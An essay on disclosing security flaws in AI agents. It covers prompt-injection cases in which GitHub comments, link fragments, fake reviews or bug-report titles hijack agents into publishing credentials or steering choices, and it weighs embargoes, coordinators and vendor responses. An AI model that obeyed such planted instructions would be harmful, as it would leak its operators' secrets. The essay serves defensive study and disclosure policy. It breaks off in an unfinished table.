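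The quality of reports has since improved, at least for curl. By April, about 15 or 16% of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities, according to Claw Times, a minor site that cites Mashable. That is at or above the level before AI tools became common, but roughly five of every six reports are still wrong. Curl was also on course to receive twice as many reports as in 2025.

Better reports help only partly, because somebody still has to repair the real flaws. Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and outside experts check the findings. By November 2, 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every repair. Still, maintainers evidently can't keep up, and Anthropic says it aims to pace its reports to what they can handle.

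GitHub changed its program twice in 2026. It first asked for a working demonstration with each report and welcomed help from AI as long as a person had validated the result. GitHub told researchers that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones. It also replaced payment with merchandise for some minor findings and made clear that cloning a malicious repository was the user's responsibility, according to a summary on daily.dev. That rule is harder to apply to AI agents, since an agent may clone a repository its operator has never looked at.

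In July, GitHub (2026) split its bug bounty program in two. The public part now pays a fixed amount for each level of severity, from $250 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Invited researchers earn about three to four times as much per report, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). To use the public part, researchers need a sufficient "signal", a score HackerOne calculates from the outcomes of their earlier reports.

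Filters like these make sense for a company with more reports than staff, but they make this kind of research harder to report. A hijack that works 28% of the time, as one did on Llama-4-Scout, will probably fail for a reviewer who tries it once before closing the report. Researchers can reduce that risk by stating how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, with the date, the model, the settings and a log of each run. Even with such a record, a signal requirement may stop an academic from reporting a serious flaw in an agent if they have never reported anything before.

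## Who should be told when several companies share the fault

A vendor can repair only its own product. Suppose an agent posts a project's password in public because the model followed a stranger's instructions, the developer gave the agent a tool it didn't need, and the operator let strangers start it. The researcher needs to tell the model's vendor, the developer, and the operator, because if she tells only one, the other two weaknesses may remain. The three may disagree about who is responsible and how soon to act.

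### How multi-party disclosure works

Disclosure rules long assumed one finder and one vendor. Art Manion of CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* that practice had to change as software came to depend on long supply chains. The standard guidance for disclosure involving several parties is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

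The finder first works out who is affected. Security teams call the supplier of a component *upstream* and a company that builds on it *downstream*, so a model vendor is upstream of an agent developer, who is upstream of the operator. Rival products with a similar design may have the same flaw. The finder usually knows one product well and has to ask its maker who else uses the faulty part. An agent's maker may not know, because operators can often switch to another company's model by changing a setting.

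Someone then has to keep the list of parties, pass messages between them and set the disclosure date. This can be the finder, the vendor whose component is at the center of the problem, or a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC. HackerOne's summary of the guidelines lists using coordinators "when appropriate" as one of six guiding concepts. A researcher with three vendors to contact can probably manage alone. A coordinator is more useful when there are hundreds of parties, or when the vendors are competitors who don't want to tell each other about unfixed flaws.

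The parties need a common disclosure date because the first one to publish may reveal the others' flaw. CERT/CC's Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder published in 2022, tracks each party's progress separately, from receiving the report to having a fix ready, but applies one embargo to the whole group. Under Vultron, parties that propose different dates should accept the earliest and then negotiate an extension, so that an embargo is in force during the negotiation. Anyone who joins later should accept the embargo before seeing the details.

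Vultron treats a repair as either ready or not ready, which doesn't fit agents perfectly because a vendor may only be able to reduce an attack's success rate, for example from 40% to 4%. The parties should agree in advance on what counts as repaired, such as no successes in 100 attempts with the reported text and close variations of it.

Secrecy can't be restored once one party publishes early, so under Vultron the embargo then ends for everyone, and the others publish whatever advice they have, even if their repairs aren't finished. The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from several makers, ended early in January 2018, when the news came out six days before the agreed date. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), a public draft, also covers the worse case in which a flaw becomes public, or attackers use it, before the vendor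 has heard of it.

The main penalty for breaking an embargo is that other companies may leave the offender out next time. An early leak about an agent is in one respect easier to handle than a leak about a processor, because the operator can switch the agent off or remove one of its tools the same day, once it hears about the problem.

### Three reports about one attack

In 2025 and 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. His own account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), describes the same pattern in all three attacks. An outsider writes instructions into a proposed change or a bug report on GitHub. The agent that processes it then runs commands and publishes the project's passwords and access tokens on GitHub too, so the attacker needs no server.

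Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same idea on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Copilot was the best defended of the three. GitHub had added a filter to hide passwords from the agent's commands, a scanner to catch leaked tokens and a firewall to limit where data could go, but Guan got past them all. The attack did require a person at the project to assign the bug report to Copilot, and it worked because that person couldn't see the hidden instructions.

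Each vendor received a separate report about its own agent.

| Vendor | First response | Payment | Repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepted the report and later raised its severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | Other commands with the same effect |
| Google | Accepted the report | $1,337 | Added protective text to the agent's instructions | The same tools |
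| GitHub | Closed the report as a known issue it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | What GitHub called an architectural limitation |

Guan got GitHub to reopen the report by reverse-engineering Copilot's published code. He showed that it contained a filter meant to block this kind of leak, which made it hard to argue that the leak was an accepted part of the design.

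The repairs were narrow. Anthropic, for example, removed one tool from its agent and left the rest, though it could have given the agent only the tools that a security review needs. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that his attack on the agent should still work in principle with different wording, though he hadn't tried to get fully past the repair.

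Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That leaves the operator to keep hostile text away from it, even though its purpose is to review proposed changes, and on a public project many of those come from strangers. Someone who installed the tool months earlier could easily miss a new passage in the documentation.

None of the vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE. According to The Next Web, Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid in November, while GitHub paid in March 2026. Guan's post appeared on April 15. For about half a year, projects that ran Anthropic's tool had no public notice that anyone had broken it. Some projects pin the version of a tool they use, so they don't get a fix until someone changes that setting. Without a CVE, security scanners can't flag the old version.

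The Next Web attributes the silence to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. This is only partly convincing, because the companies had a process available and apparently didn't use it. FIRST's guidelines already covered flaws that several companies share, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak an identifier in 2025.

A single coordinated case would probably have helped. When GitHub first closed the Copilot report, a coordinator could have shown it that another company had rated a closely related attack as critical. The coordinator could also have asked GitHub, as the host of the projects that used the three agents, to warn them. Guan's account mentions only one report to GitHub, about GitHub's own agent. By default, GitHub withholds secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project. The projects most at risk were those that had overridden this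 default, and GitHub was well placed to find them.

A CVE can also fail to reach the people who need it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a fault in Claude Code that made a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allow all of it. The fault's CVE record listed a software library inside Claude Code instead of Claude Code itself. Guan, who hadn't found this fault, complained that most users don't know the library exists. Teams that relied on the setting between October 20 and November 26, 2025 had no protection from it, and Claude Code users received no notice of this afterward.

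Guan also reported another way around the same protection on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. Anthropic said its own staff had found the flaw and shipped a fix on March 31. That is a good reason not to pay him, but it doesn't explain why the release notes left the flaw out, since users of older versions were exposed no matter who found it.

### Telling the projects as well

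Guan and four researchers from Johns Hopkins then searched for the same weakness across GitHub. They examined 112,568 workflows, the files that tell GitHub which automatic tasks to run for a project, and found 4,174 that an outsider could hijack (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Comment and Control*). They also found eight such workflows in the public templates of n8n, another automation service. They attacked only private copies that contained invented passwords.

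The 4,182 cases depended on just 17 shared components, such as the official GitHub tools for Claude Code and Gemini. Fendley and colleagues reported to the components' maintainers and, where applicable, to the owners of the workflows built on them. They gave everyone 45 days. By the time they wrote, they had received seven acknowledgments and seven repairs or mitigations.

They list 11 of their findings as examples. Three had earned a bounty, four had an acknowledgment, and four were still marked only as reported. One bounty was for Streamlit, a popular tool for building data apps, whose owner, Snowflake, is among the companies that paid. Streamlit is an operator here because it ran another company's agent. An operator with a security team and a budget can evidently handle such a report as well as a vendor can.

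Most operators have neither. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) has the most detailed record of what happens when researchers contact operators directly. The study confirmed 496 exploitable workflows, including 153 that others had already reported but the projects hadn't fixed. Of the remaining 343, the team prioritized 187 whose projects had some followers or had run the workflow successfully.

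- For 102 of the 187, the project offered no private way to report a flaw. The team asked the maintainers to set one up and withheld the details until then.
- The team sent formal reports about the other 85 and received 26 responses.
- Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases, which is 28% of those reported and 13% of the 187.

More repairs may have followed since the team reported these figures. Two of the cases received CVEs and seven more were pending, most of them for very small projects. Users of one project with four followers were therefore likely to get a better public record than Anthropic, Google or GitHub had given their users.

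The team couldn't have avoided this work by writing to the makers of the shared components instead. One component, which sends text to a model and returns the answer, accounted for 393 of the 496 cases. But in 419 cases, a script or later step in the project's workflow used the model's answer to run a command or change something on GitHub. The maker of the component can't repair what a project does with the answer afterward, so in those cases the operator had to know.

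Component makers can still prevent many attacks. Before checking for protections, the team found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach something dangerous. A restriction on who could start the agent blocked the attack in 362 of them. The component's own settings supplied that restriction in 335 cases, and only 27 projects relied entirely on a check they had written themselves. Operators seem much more likely to use a protection that comes with the product than to build one.

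### Whom researchers leave out

Two other papers from 2026 made nearly opposite choices about the model vendors. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) steered shopping and travel agents with fake reviews that contained no instructions. A review might claim that a tour company had abandoned a family in an emergency and recommend a competitor. The agents rejected the accused company for safety reasons and chose the attacker's listing in 60.4% of trials, almost as often as with ordinary prompt injection (66.0%). Two commercial detectors let most of the reviews through because they contained no commands to detect.

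Zendel and colleagues notified the providers of every model they tested, the makers of four browser agents, and both detector companies. Judging by the products in the paper, they notified eleven companies. Each notice included a defensive instruction for the agent to look for independent confirmation before rejecting a business on safety grounds. In the team's tests, this instruction cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%.

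The wide notice makes sense for this flaw because each recipient could act without waiting for the others. The browser companies could add the instruction almost immediately, while the model providers could work on the underlying behavior and the detector companies on recognizing such reviews. Including a ready-made defense also makes a report much harder to dismiss. But the vendors still needed time to consider the defense, because an agent that waits for confirmation may also ignore a single honest reviewer who warns of a real danger. The notice could also do little about copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

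More recipients make a leak more likely. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking the details during the embargo, the chance that at least one of eleven companies leaks them is about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹). In this case a leak would probably do limited damage, since businesses have faked reviews for years and the attack takes no technical skill. A leak would do much more damage if it revealed a text that makes an agent hand over passwords.

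The list notably omits review platforms. Zendel and colleagues point out that platforms already analyze account histories and networks of reviewers, which could give agents stronger evidence than the text of a page. A platform could also delete the fake reviews, which would protect every agent at once. The paper gives no reason for leaving platforms out. They weren't at fault, since the team ran the attack on its own test page, but they could still have helped.

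*MUZZLE* reported its attacks to the two agent developers and to Mozilla, which employs two of the authors, but not to OpenAI or Alibaba, whose models it used. The paper justifies this by describing prompt injection as a known class of threat that both companies already study, rather than a traditional vulnerability that deserves a CVE.

This reasoning is sound for the CVE, and the vendors can generate the attacks themselves with the team's published tool. However, the paper reports 44 specific attacks that a vendor could use when training its models to resist injection. In a comparison on three sandboxed applications, the tool's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs, against 20% for an older method. If the vendors' general knowledge of the threat were reason enough not to tell them, the team needn't have written to the agent developers either, since they had surely heard of prompt injection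 too.

The argument for not telling the model vendors weakened when the developers still hadn't responded by mid-June, particularly because none of the agents tested had a dedicated defense against such attacks. By then, the vendors were among the few parties left who could make the agents safer. A researcher who initially leaves someone off the disclosure list should reconsider when the people on it don't answer, and contacting a coordinator such as CERT/CC is a sensible next step.

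### When vendors answer the same report differently

Vendors who have all been told about a flaw can also disagree about whether to fix it. In November 2025 the security company Cato Networks described HashJack, an attack that hides instructions in the final part of a web link. Browsers don't send this part to the website, but an AI assistant built into the browser may read the whole link and treat the hidden text as part of a trusted page. Cato reported the problem to Microsoft, Perplexity and Google. By Cato's account, Microsoft and Perplexity changed their assistants, while Google classed the behavior as intended and declined to fix it.

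Google's position is defensible because the victim has to open an attacker's link and then ask the assistant something, much as in ordinary phishing. But two competitors chose to change similar products. Customers can judge for themselves only if they can see all three companies' responses together.

HashJack also shows the risk of using a standard list of recipients. The website named in the link looks responsible for what the assistant tells the user, but its servers never receive the hidden text, so its owner can't detect the attack or filter it out. The researcher has little reason to tell the owner before the repair, although the website's support staff would benefit from a public explanation afterward.

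CERT/CC handled a related problem in April 2025 by publishing a single note about two jailbreaks that worked on many large chat services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its notes list each vendor's status and any statement it has made, so readers can see who has repaired a flaw, who disputes it and who hasn't answered. A similar note would have suited Guan's case. GitHub might have been slower to call the Copilot flaw a known issue if it had known its answer would appear beside Anthropic's rating of 9.4.

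### One report for many recipients

Writing to several companies is tedious and confusing. In 2025, Longpre and many co-authors proposed that AI companies accept a standard form for reporting flaws and that a shared center pass the reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* implements part of this proposal.

The team first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents. Only eight of the organizations receiving reports coordinated with others, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE's incident system. Several AI researchers had already asked the team where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. They often needed to fill in several different forms.

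In the new system, a reporter answers a few questions about the type of flaw and then sees only the fields that apply. Six of the 17 to 30 fields are required. The system produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The reporter can download it and send it privately, or have the system deliver it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once.

Developers told the team that they need more than a model's name to investigate a flaw. Anthropic, for example, also needs to know the version and the access route, because people can use Claude through its website, its API or another company's product, such as Cursor. When an agent has been hijacked, the access route also shows who else should get the report.

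The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and had security researchers try the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. This trial can show whether the form is clear and quick to complete. Finding out whether shared reports lead to faster repairs would require following real cases until each recipient had acted or refused.

Making it easy to send a report to several companies would probably multiply bad reports. If five reports were wrong for each correct one, roughly the rate at curl, and every report went to ten companies, their staff would read about 50 useless copies for every real flaw. A coordinator could avoid most of this waste by checking each report once before forwarding it, but would need the staff to do so.

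The system also largely leaves out operators, the businesses and volunteers who run agents. The team consulted developers, coordinators, researchers, bounty platforms and policy groups, but its list has no category for operators. The system delivers reports to organizations that have agreed to receive them, and a project without a private address for security reports is unlikely to be among them.

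### Working out the order for one hijacking

Suppose a small software project uses an agent to sort its bug reports. A volunteer team develops the agent, a large company supplies the model, and GitHub hosts the project. A researcher testing a replica finds that any outsider can write a bug report that makes the agent publish the project's access token. Another 999 projects use the same agent. The speeds below are rough estimates.

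| Party | Part in the cause | Possible repair | Speed | What it must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gave the agent a powerful token and let outsiders start it | Switch the agent off, replace the token, restrict who can start it | Minutes after reading the message | Which agent and setting are unsafe, and which token to replace |
| Agent developer | Gave the agent tools it didn't need | Release a version with fewer tools and safer settings | Days or weeks, plus the time operators take to update | Everything, including a demonstration |
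| Platform | Carries text that people can't see but agents can read | Warn projects, remove hostile reports, limit what tokens can do | Hours for a warning, months for a redesign | The pattern to look for and how to recognize affected projects |
| Model vendor | Supplied a model that obeyed the outsider | Add a filter, then train the model to resist | Days for a filter, months for training | The text, model version, settings and success rate |
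| Users of the project's software | None | Check recent releases for tampering | Varies | Whether anyone misused the token, and from what date |

Researchers could tell whoever caused the problem. This rule is fair, and it sends the report to people who can stop the mistake from recurring. But researchers would have to decide who is to blame before writing to anyone, and each of the four parties in the table that helped cause the problem can point to another, as Anthropic did in its reply to Guan.

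The alternative is to tell whoever can reduce the harm soonest. For one project, that is clearly the operator, who can switch the agent off in minutes, but the choice is less clear for all 1,000. If operators respond as they did in the GitHub study, where 24 of 187 priority cases ended in an accepted report or a repair, writing to each of them would protect about 128 projects. Suppose those 128 act on the third day, while the developer would need 30 days to release a repair that 60% of projects then install automatically. Over 90 days, 1,000 unprotected projects would have a total of 90,000 days of exposure.

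| Whom the researcher tells | Days of exposure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90,000 | 0% |
| Operators only | 78,864 | 12% |
| Developer only | 54,000 | 40% |
| Both | 47,484 | 47% |

Telling the developer removes more than three times as much exposure as telling the operators, even though each operator can act ten times as fast. This result depends on the assumptions, including how many projects install the fix automatically. If only 10% did, the developer's fix would remove less than 7% of the exposure, and telling the operators would be better. A researcher can often estimate this share beforehand, because a project's public workflow file shows whether it pins the version it uses.

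The order should also change if attackers already know about the flaw. Thirty days is then too long to wait for the developer, and the most valuable step is for the platform to quickly warn all 1,000 projects. The platform can also reach the projects that have no private address for reports.

Reducing harm is therefore the better guide to whom to tell first, provided the researcher counts everyone at risk and not just the project she studied. Its main drawback is that volunteers may end up repairing a problem that a well-funded vendor created, which leaves the vendor under less pressure to act. The researcher can limit this by reporting to the vendor on the same day and stating which default setting caused the problem.

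The message to operators can be much shorter than the one to the vendor. Operators need the name of the agent, the affected versions and the setting to change, but not the text that hijacks the agent. If one of 1,000 such messages leaks, an attacker learns that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, but still has to work out the attack.

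## When to publish, and how much

Researchers can tell operators which setting to change in a short private message, but they also want to publish, preferably with enough detail for others to check the work. They disagree about when publishing is acceptable. Some hold everything back until the vendor has a fix or a set deadline passes, while others would publish early so that operators can protect themselves. Michael Bargury, a founder of Zenity, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) that defenders should share successful attacks openly. Some vendors use confidentiality agreements to keep the decision for themselves.

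Much of this disagreement is about facts. Secrecy is most useful when a lasting fix is on the way, and it does the most harm when operators could have protected themselves if they had known about the attack. It also matters how quickly attackers can rebuild an attack from a hint, because that determines whether a researcher can warn people without helping attackers.

### Waiting for a fix or a deadline

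If nobody else knows about a flaw, keeping it secret protects every operator while the vendor fixes it, and a publication deadline stops the vendor from putting off the fix. This approach works best for an agent that runs on the vendor's own servers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers, so publishing the attack afterward exposed no customer to it.

Embargo lengths vary widely. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026), a message to a mailing list on open-source security, gives a limit of 14 days for flaws reported to the list and 90 days for flaws reported to the software's maintainers. Among the studies of agents, Fendley and colleagues gave 45 days and Zendel and colleagues gave 90. The longer the embargo, the more likely an attacker is to find the flaw independently. If the chance is 1% a day, the cumulative chance is 13% over 14 days, 36% over 45 and 60% over 90.

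AI has probably raised the daily chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, said he was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. Dahlman replied that the ease of rediscovery depends on whether the finder used a small model on a home computer or spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing. He added that dropping the embargo doesn't produce a fix any sooner, and that the interruption slows maintainers down. Stanley (2026) settled on the milder rule of avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary. A second report of the same flaw would be a good reason to shorten an embargo, since it shows that independent discovery is possible.

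Fixed disclosure deadlines assume that somebody has time to write a patch. The security firm Wiz reported serious flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, on August 24, 2026. In the planned timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, PHP's developers acknowledged the report on September 21, nearly halfway to the release of the fix, due on October 21. Maintainers also couldn't keep up with the flaws that Anthropic's search found, and according to Risky Bulletin, Anthropic expected details to become public as deadlines expired.

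CVE identifiers can also arrive after an embargo ends. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, says GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks (Willison quotes him). At that pace, a project with a 14-day embargo would have to publish without one.

### Ten minutes from fix to probe

Attempts to exploit a flaw can begin within minutes of a fix being posted publicly. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, describes a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw could let a visitor read files outside the folder a server is meant to share. OSV's advisory, *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), dates the private report to August 11 and the public proposal of a fix to August 14. Madhavapeddy posted the fix openly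 so that others could review it, and within about ten minutes his own website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw.

He also tested how much an attacker would need to know by telling an AI agent only roughly what kind of flaw to look for. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent built a working attack on a local server in under a minute.

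The ten-minute figure comes from one server on one day. Scanners have tried this type of attack on websites for decades, and Madhavapeddy doesn't say how many such requests his site normally gets, so some of the timing may be coincidence. The experiment with his own agent is better evidence that a hint is enough. He also cites a 2024 study in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and one without them. GPT-4 is now a very old model.

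Attackers were slower in other cases he collected. They first tried to exploit a flaw in the programming tool marimo nine hours after the advisory, and one in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, after 20 hours. By one industry measure, exploitation now begins on average seven days before the patch, compared with about 63 days after it in 2018–19. That average must include many flaws that attackers found first, and for those an embargo only kept defenders uninformed.

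A distinction in Madhavapeddy's own article limits how far this applies to AI agents. He points out that a company like Google can push fixes straight to its users, while OCaml's maintainers don't control the machines their software runs on. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026) could only ask people to upgrade as soon as possible. At the end of August, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) still listed the packages in that Linux system as vulnerable.

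When a vendor updates a hosted agent, attackers have no public patch to study, and customers have nothing to install. The cohttp case therefore gives little reason not to publish after such a fix, but more reason to avoid hints beforehand. An injection is ordinary text, so someone who learns that an assistant obeys instructions in calendar invitations has little left to work out. People who run agents on their own machines, and GitHub projects that pin an old version of a component, have the same problem as cohttp's users.

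### Warning operators before there is a fix

The best argument for publishing early is that operators who know about a flaw can choose to switch the agent off immediately. Under an embargo, other people decide for them that they will keep running the risk. If attackers already know about the flaw, the embargo hides it only from operators. The argument is a good one when most operators will hear the warning and act on it.

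But a public warning also reaches attackers. Suppose some operators protect themselves at once, and the warning increases attacks on the rest. If 13% act, which is the share of priority cases that maintainers accepted or fixed in the GitHub workflow study, the warning does net harm once it raises attacks by more than about 15%. If 60% act, attacks on the others could grow to 2.5 times their old level before the warning did net harm, and if 95% act, to 20 times. (The maintainers in that study got individual messages, so a public notice might do better or worse.)

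A warning can sometimes be useful without identifying the flaw. For example, "Turn off automatic updates for this program until Thursday" protects people and reveals fairly little to an attacker, whereas "Don't let outsiders start this agent" reveals most of the attack.

### Cline's unanswered report

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent, which could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could hijack it through the title of a bug report and then steal the credentials for publishing Cline. With those credentials, the attacker could have sent a malicious update to millions of developers.

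| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 and 18, February 7 | Khan tries again and gets nothing but a ticket number |
| January 28 | Someone else uses the attack on Cline's real project |
| February 9 | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent within about 30 minutes |
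| February 10 | An anonymous emailer tells Khan they have working credentials, and he forwards this to Cline |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan it has replaced all the credentials |
| February 17 | Someone publishes an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installs OpenClaw |

Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) uses an archive of GitHub activity to date the first attack on Cline to January 28, twelve days before Khan's post about the flaw. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) had reported that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the post, so the publication at first appeared to have caused the misuse. Khan had followed good practice by testing the attack on a copy of Cline's project, but the copy was public. The intruder's text closely resembled Khan's, and Bargury concludes that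 the intruder probably found it in that copy.

The same account had probed a project that another company set up for bug bounty hunters, so Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug bounty hunter. This person may plausibly have published the altered version in February too, but that is an inference.

Khan (2026) complains in *Clinejection* that a private report and repeated messages achieved nothing until he went public. Cline conceded to him that its response time had been "unacceptable". Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff replacing the credentials deleted the wrong one, and that the page they used to check showed no active credentials. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to The Hacker News (2026).

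Cline calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody had changed Cline's own code. A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs also rated the impact as low, since the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. But "benign" is generous for an agent with broad powers installed on a developer's machine without permission, and whoever used the credential could just as easily have delivered real malware.

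Khan's decision to publish after 39 days looks right. A strict 90-day embargo would have run until April 1, and nothing suggests that Cline would have acted any sooner without the publicity. If Khan had published in mid-January, after two weeks of silence, Cline would probably have removed the agent before anyone stole the credentials. Publishing that early would still have been risky, because other attackers might have acted faster than Cline. Khan's timeline doesn't include contacting a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which might have got a response from Cline without that risk.

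Khan published a working attack on February 9, while the agent was still running. Readers would have lost little if the attack had been left out, but the omission probably wouldn't have given Cline much more time either, because the agent's settings were public and another security firm had already described that type of misconfiguration.

### Sharing injections like malware

Bargury (2025) starts from the familiar point that prompt injection has no complete fix, and adds that calling an injection "fixed" because one text is blocked gives defenders false confidence. He would therefore treat injections like malware. Security companies share a new virus's fingerprint as soon as possible so that everyone can block it, instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft and waiting for a patch. Open demonstrations would also let customers see what a powerful agent can be made to do before they buy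 it.

Sharing hashes works less well for prompt injections than for malware. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it identifies the malware without giving anyone a copy. But an attacker can reword an injection in seconds, and the new text will have a completely different hash. To recognize variations, defenders need the text itself, which attackers can also use.

There is good evidence that such texts help defenders. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied a type of injection that existing detectors often missed. The attacks succeeded in 34.3% of cases without a detector, and in about 8% after the team retrained two existing detectors on examples. This supports sharing injections among defenders, but a closed group of vendors and security companies could get most of the same benefit.

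Bargury makes an exception for faults in an agent's architecture, where he thinks private disclosure still has a place. Cline's case falls under this exception, because removing the agent's ability to run commands would have stopped the attack however the attacker worded it. EchoLeak probably does too. His proposal therefore keeps the most serious cases under embargo and mainly frees researchers to publish yet another prompt that makes an agent misbehave, which would be of little use to a vendor as a private report.

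### Letting the vendor decide

Confidentiality agreements are most common for jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, AI Frontiers, 2026) compares two programs at Anthropic. The closed one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted, sign an agreement and submit to a grading scheme that outsiders can't see. The terms, as quoted in the article, forbid disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without consent. In OpenAI's equivalent program, confidentiality covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

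Anthropic's open, unpaid program covers jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and report it to other vendors.

The best argument for the closed program is that its findings can stay dangerous after the vendor fixes the flaw. If a jailbreak produces usable instructions for a weapon, blocking the jailbreak doesn't make the instructions harmless, and the same method may work on a competitor's model. The vendor also knows best whether its fix holds. Payment gives people a legitimate alternative to selling what they find, and Anthropic has raised the danger of such sales.

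Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the programs better than the severity of the risk does. The US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber abilities, and Anthropic then needed to show it had a credible process. They may well be right, but there is also a legitimate reason to treat the two fields differently, because companies can patch software after an attack method gets out and there is no equivalent way to protect a population from a weapon.

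Even so, that reason justifies hiding the instructions and full prompts, but not hiding, years later, that a jailbreak existed and how long the repair took. The article proposes agreements that protect the dangerous material but allow a general account after the fix, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected vendors. At present, researchers who sign an agreement can't be sure they may warn a second company. Vendors also have other reasons for silence, such as protecting their reputations and keeping a record of known risks from helping someone who sues them.

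The case for permanent secrecy is much weaker for hijacked agents. A proper test produces a stolen email from the researcher's own account, which is no use to a terrorist. Once the vendor has blocked the attack, secrecy mainly protects the vendor's reputation.

### Publishing part of a finding

Researchers can also publish a result but hold back some of what an attacker would need. The tool-call smuggling study left out the names of affected components while its vulnerability reports were still open. Other researchers delay releasing their data, share it only with people they have vetted, or release a defense before the attack.

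Szczepaniak and colleagues did several of these at once in September 2026. They studied injections that an agent reads but acts on only after a later event, such as the user thanking it at the end of a conversation. They made 30 attempts on each of nine products, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, using only their own accounts and invented data. The attacks succeeded in 43% to 83% of attempts, compared with at most 3% for texts that demanded immediate action.

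The paper names all nine products, although the team hadn't finished notifying the vendors. It gives only overall success rates for each product and withholds the dataset, the attack generator and product-specific details until every vendor has been notified and has had a standard period to respond. In the meantime, vetted researchers can request the generator and the team's detector.

Naming the products probably did little harm. The attack worked on all nine, so an attacker would have tried them anyway, and another researcher had shown a delayed attack on Google's Gemini in 2024. The order of events is harder to defend, because writing to the vendors was a small job next to running the study, and any vendor that hadn't been told found out at the same time as the attackers. Withholding the generator won't delay a capable attacker for long if an agent can rebuild an exploit from a rumor,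 and the paper also explains how the attacks are built and prints examples of their parts.

Delaying the release of the original texts slows other researchers. A success rate of 43% in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about a quarter to three fifths, and outsiders can't narrow that range without the texts. By the time outsiders get the texts, the vendors may have changed the products. The experiments on open-weight models are less affected by this problem, because anyone can keep a copy of the same model.

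The team is warning operators about the attack but withholding its detector. In the team's tests, the detector cut the attack's success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless documents. Publishing it would help operators, but it would also let attackers revise a text until it passed, and the team hasn't tested the detector against anyone doing that. The detector also isn't ready for general use. With a threshold set on emails, it flagged 46% of harmless full-length Wikipedia articles.

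Vetting researchers by their employer could also exclude independent ones like Khan. OpenUK, which promotes open technology, warns of a similar problem with commercial services that give paying members early fixes for open-source software, because those who can pay are protected first.

A defense is often the easiest part to release early. Zendel and colleagues sent vendors an instruction to seek confirmation before rejecting a business on safety grounds, which operators could have used without seeing the fake reviews. But an attacker can infer from such a specific defense what kind of review to write.

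| Choice | Cost to replication | Cost to operators |
|---|---|---|
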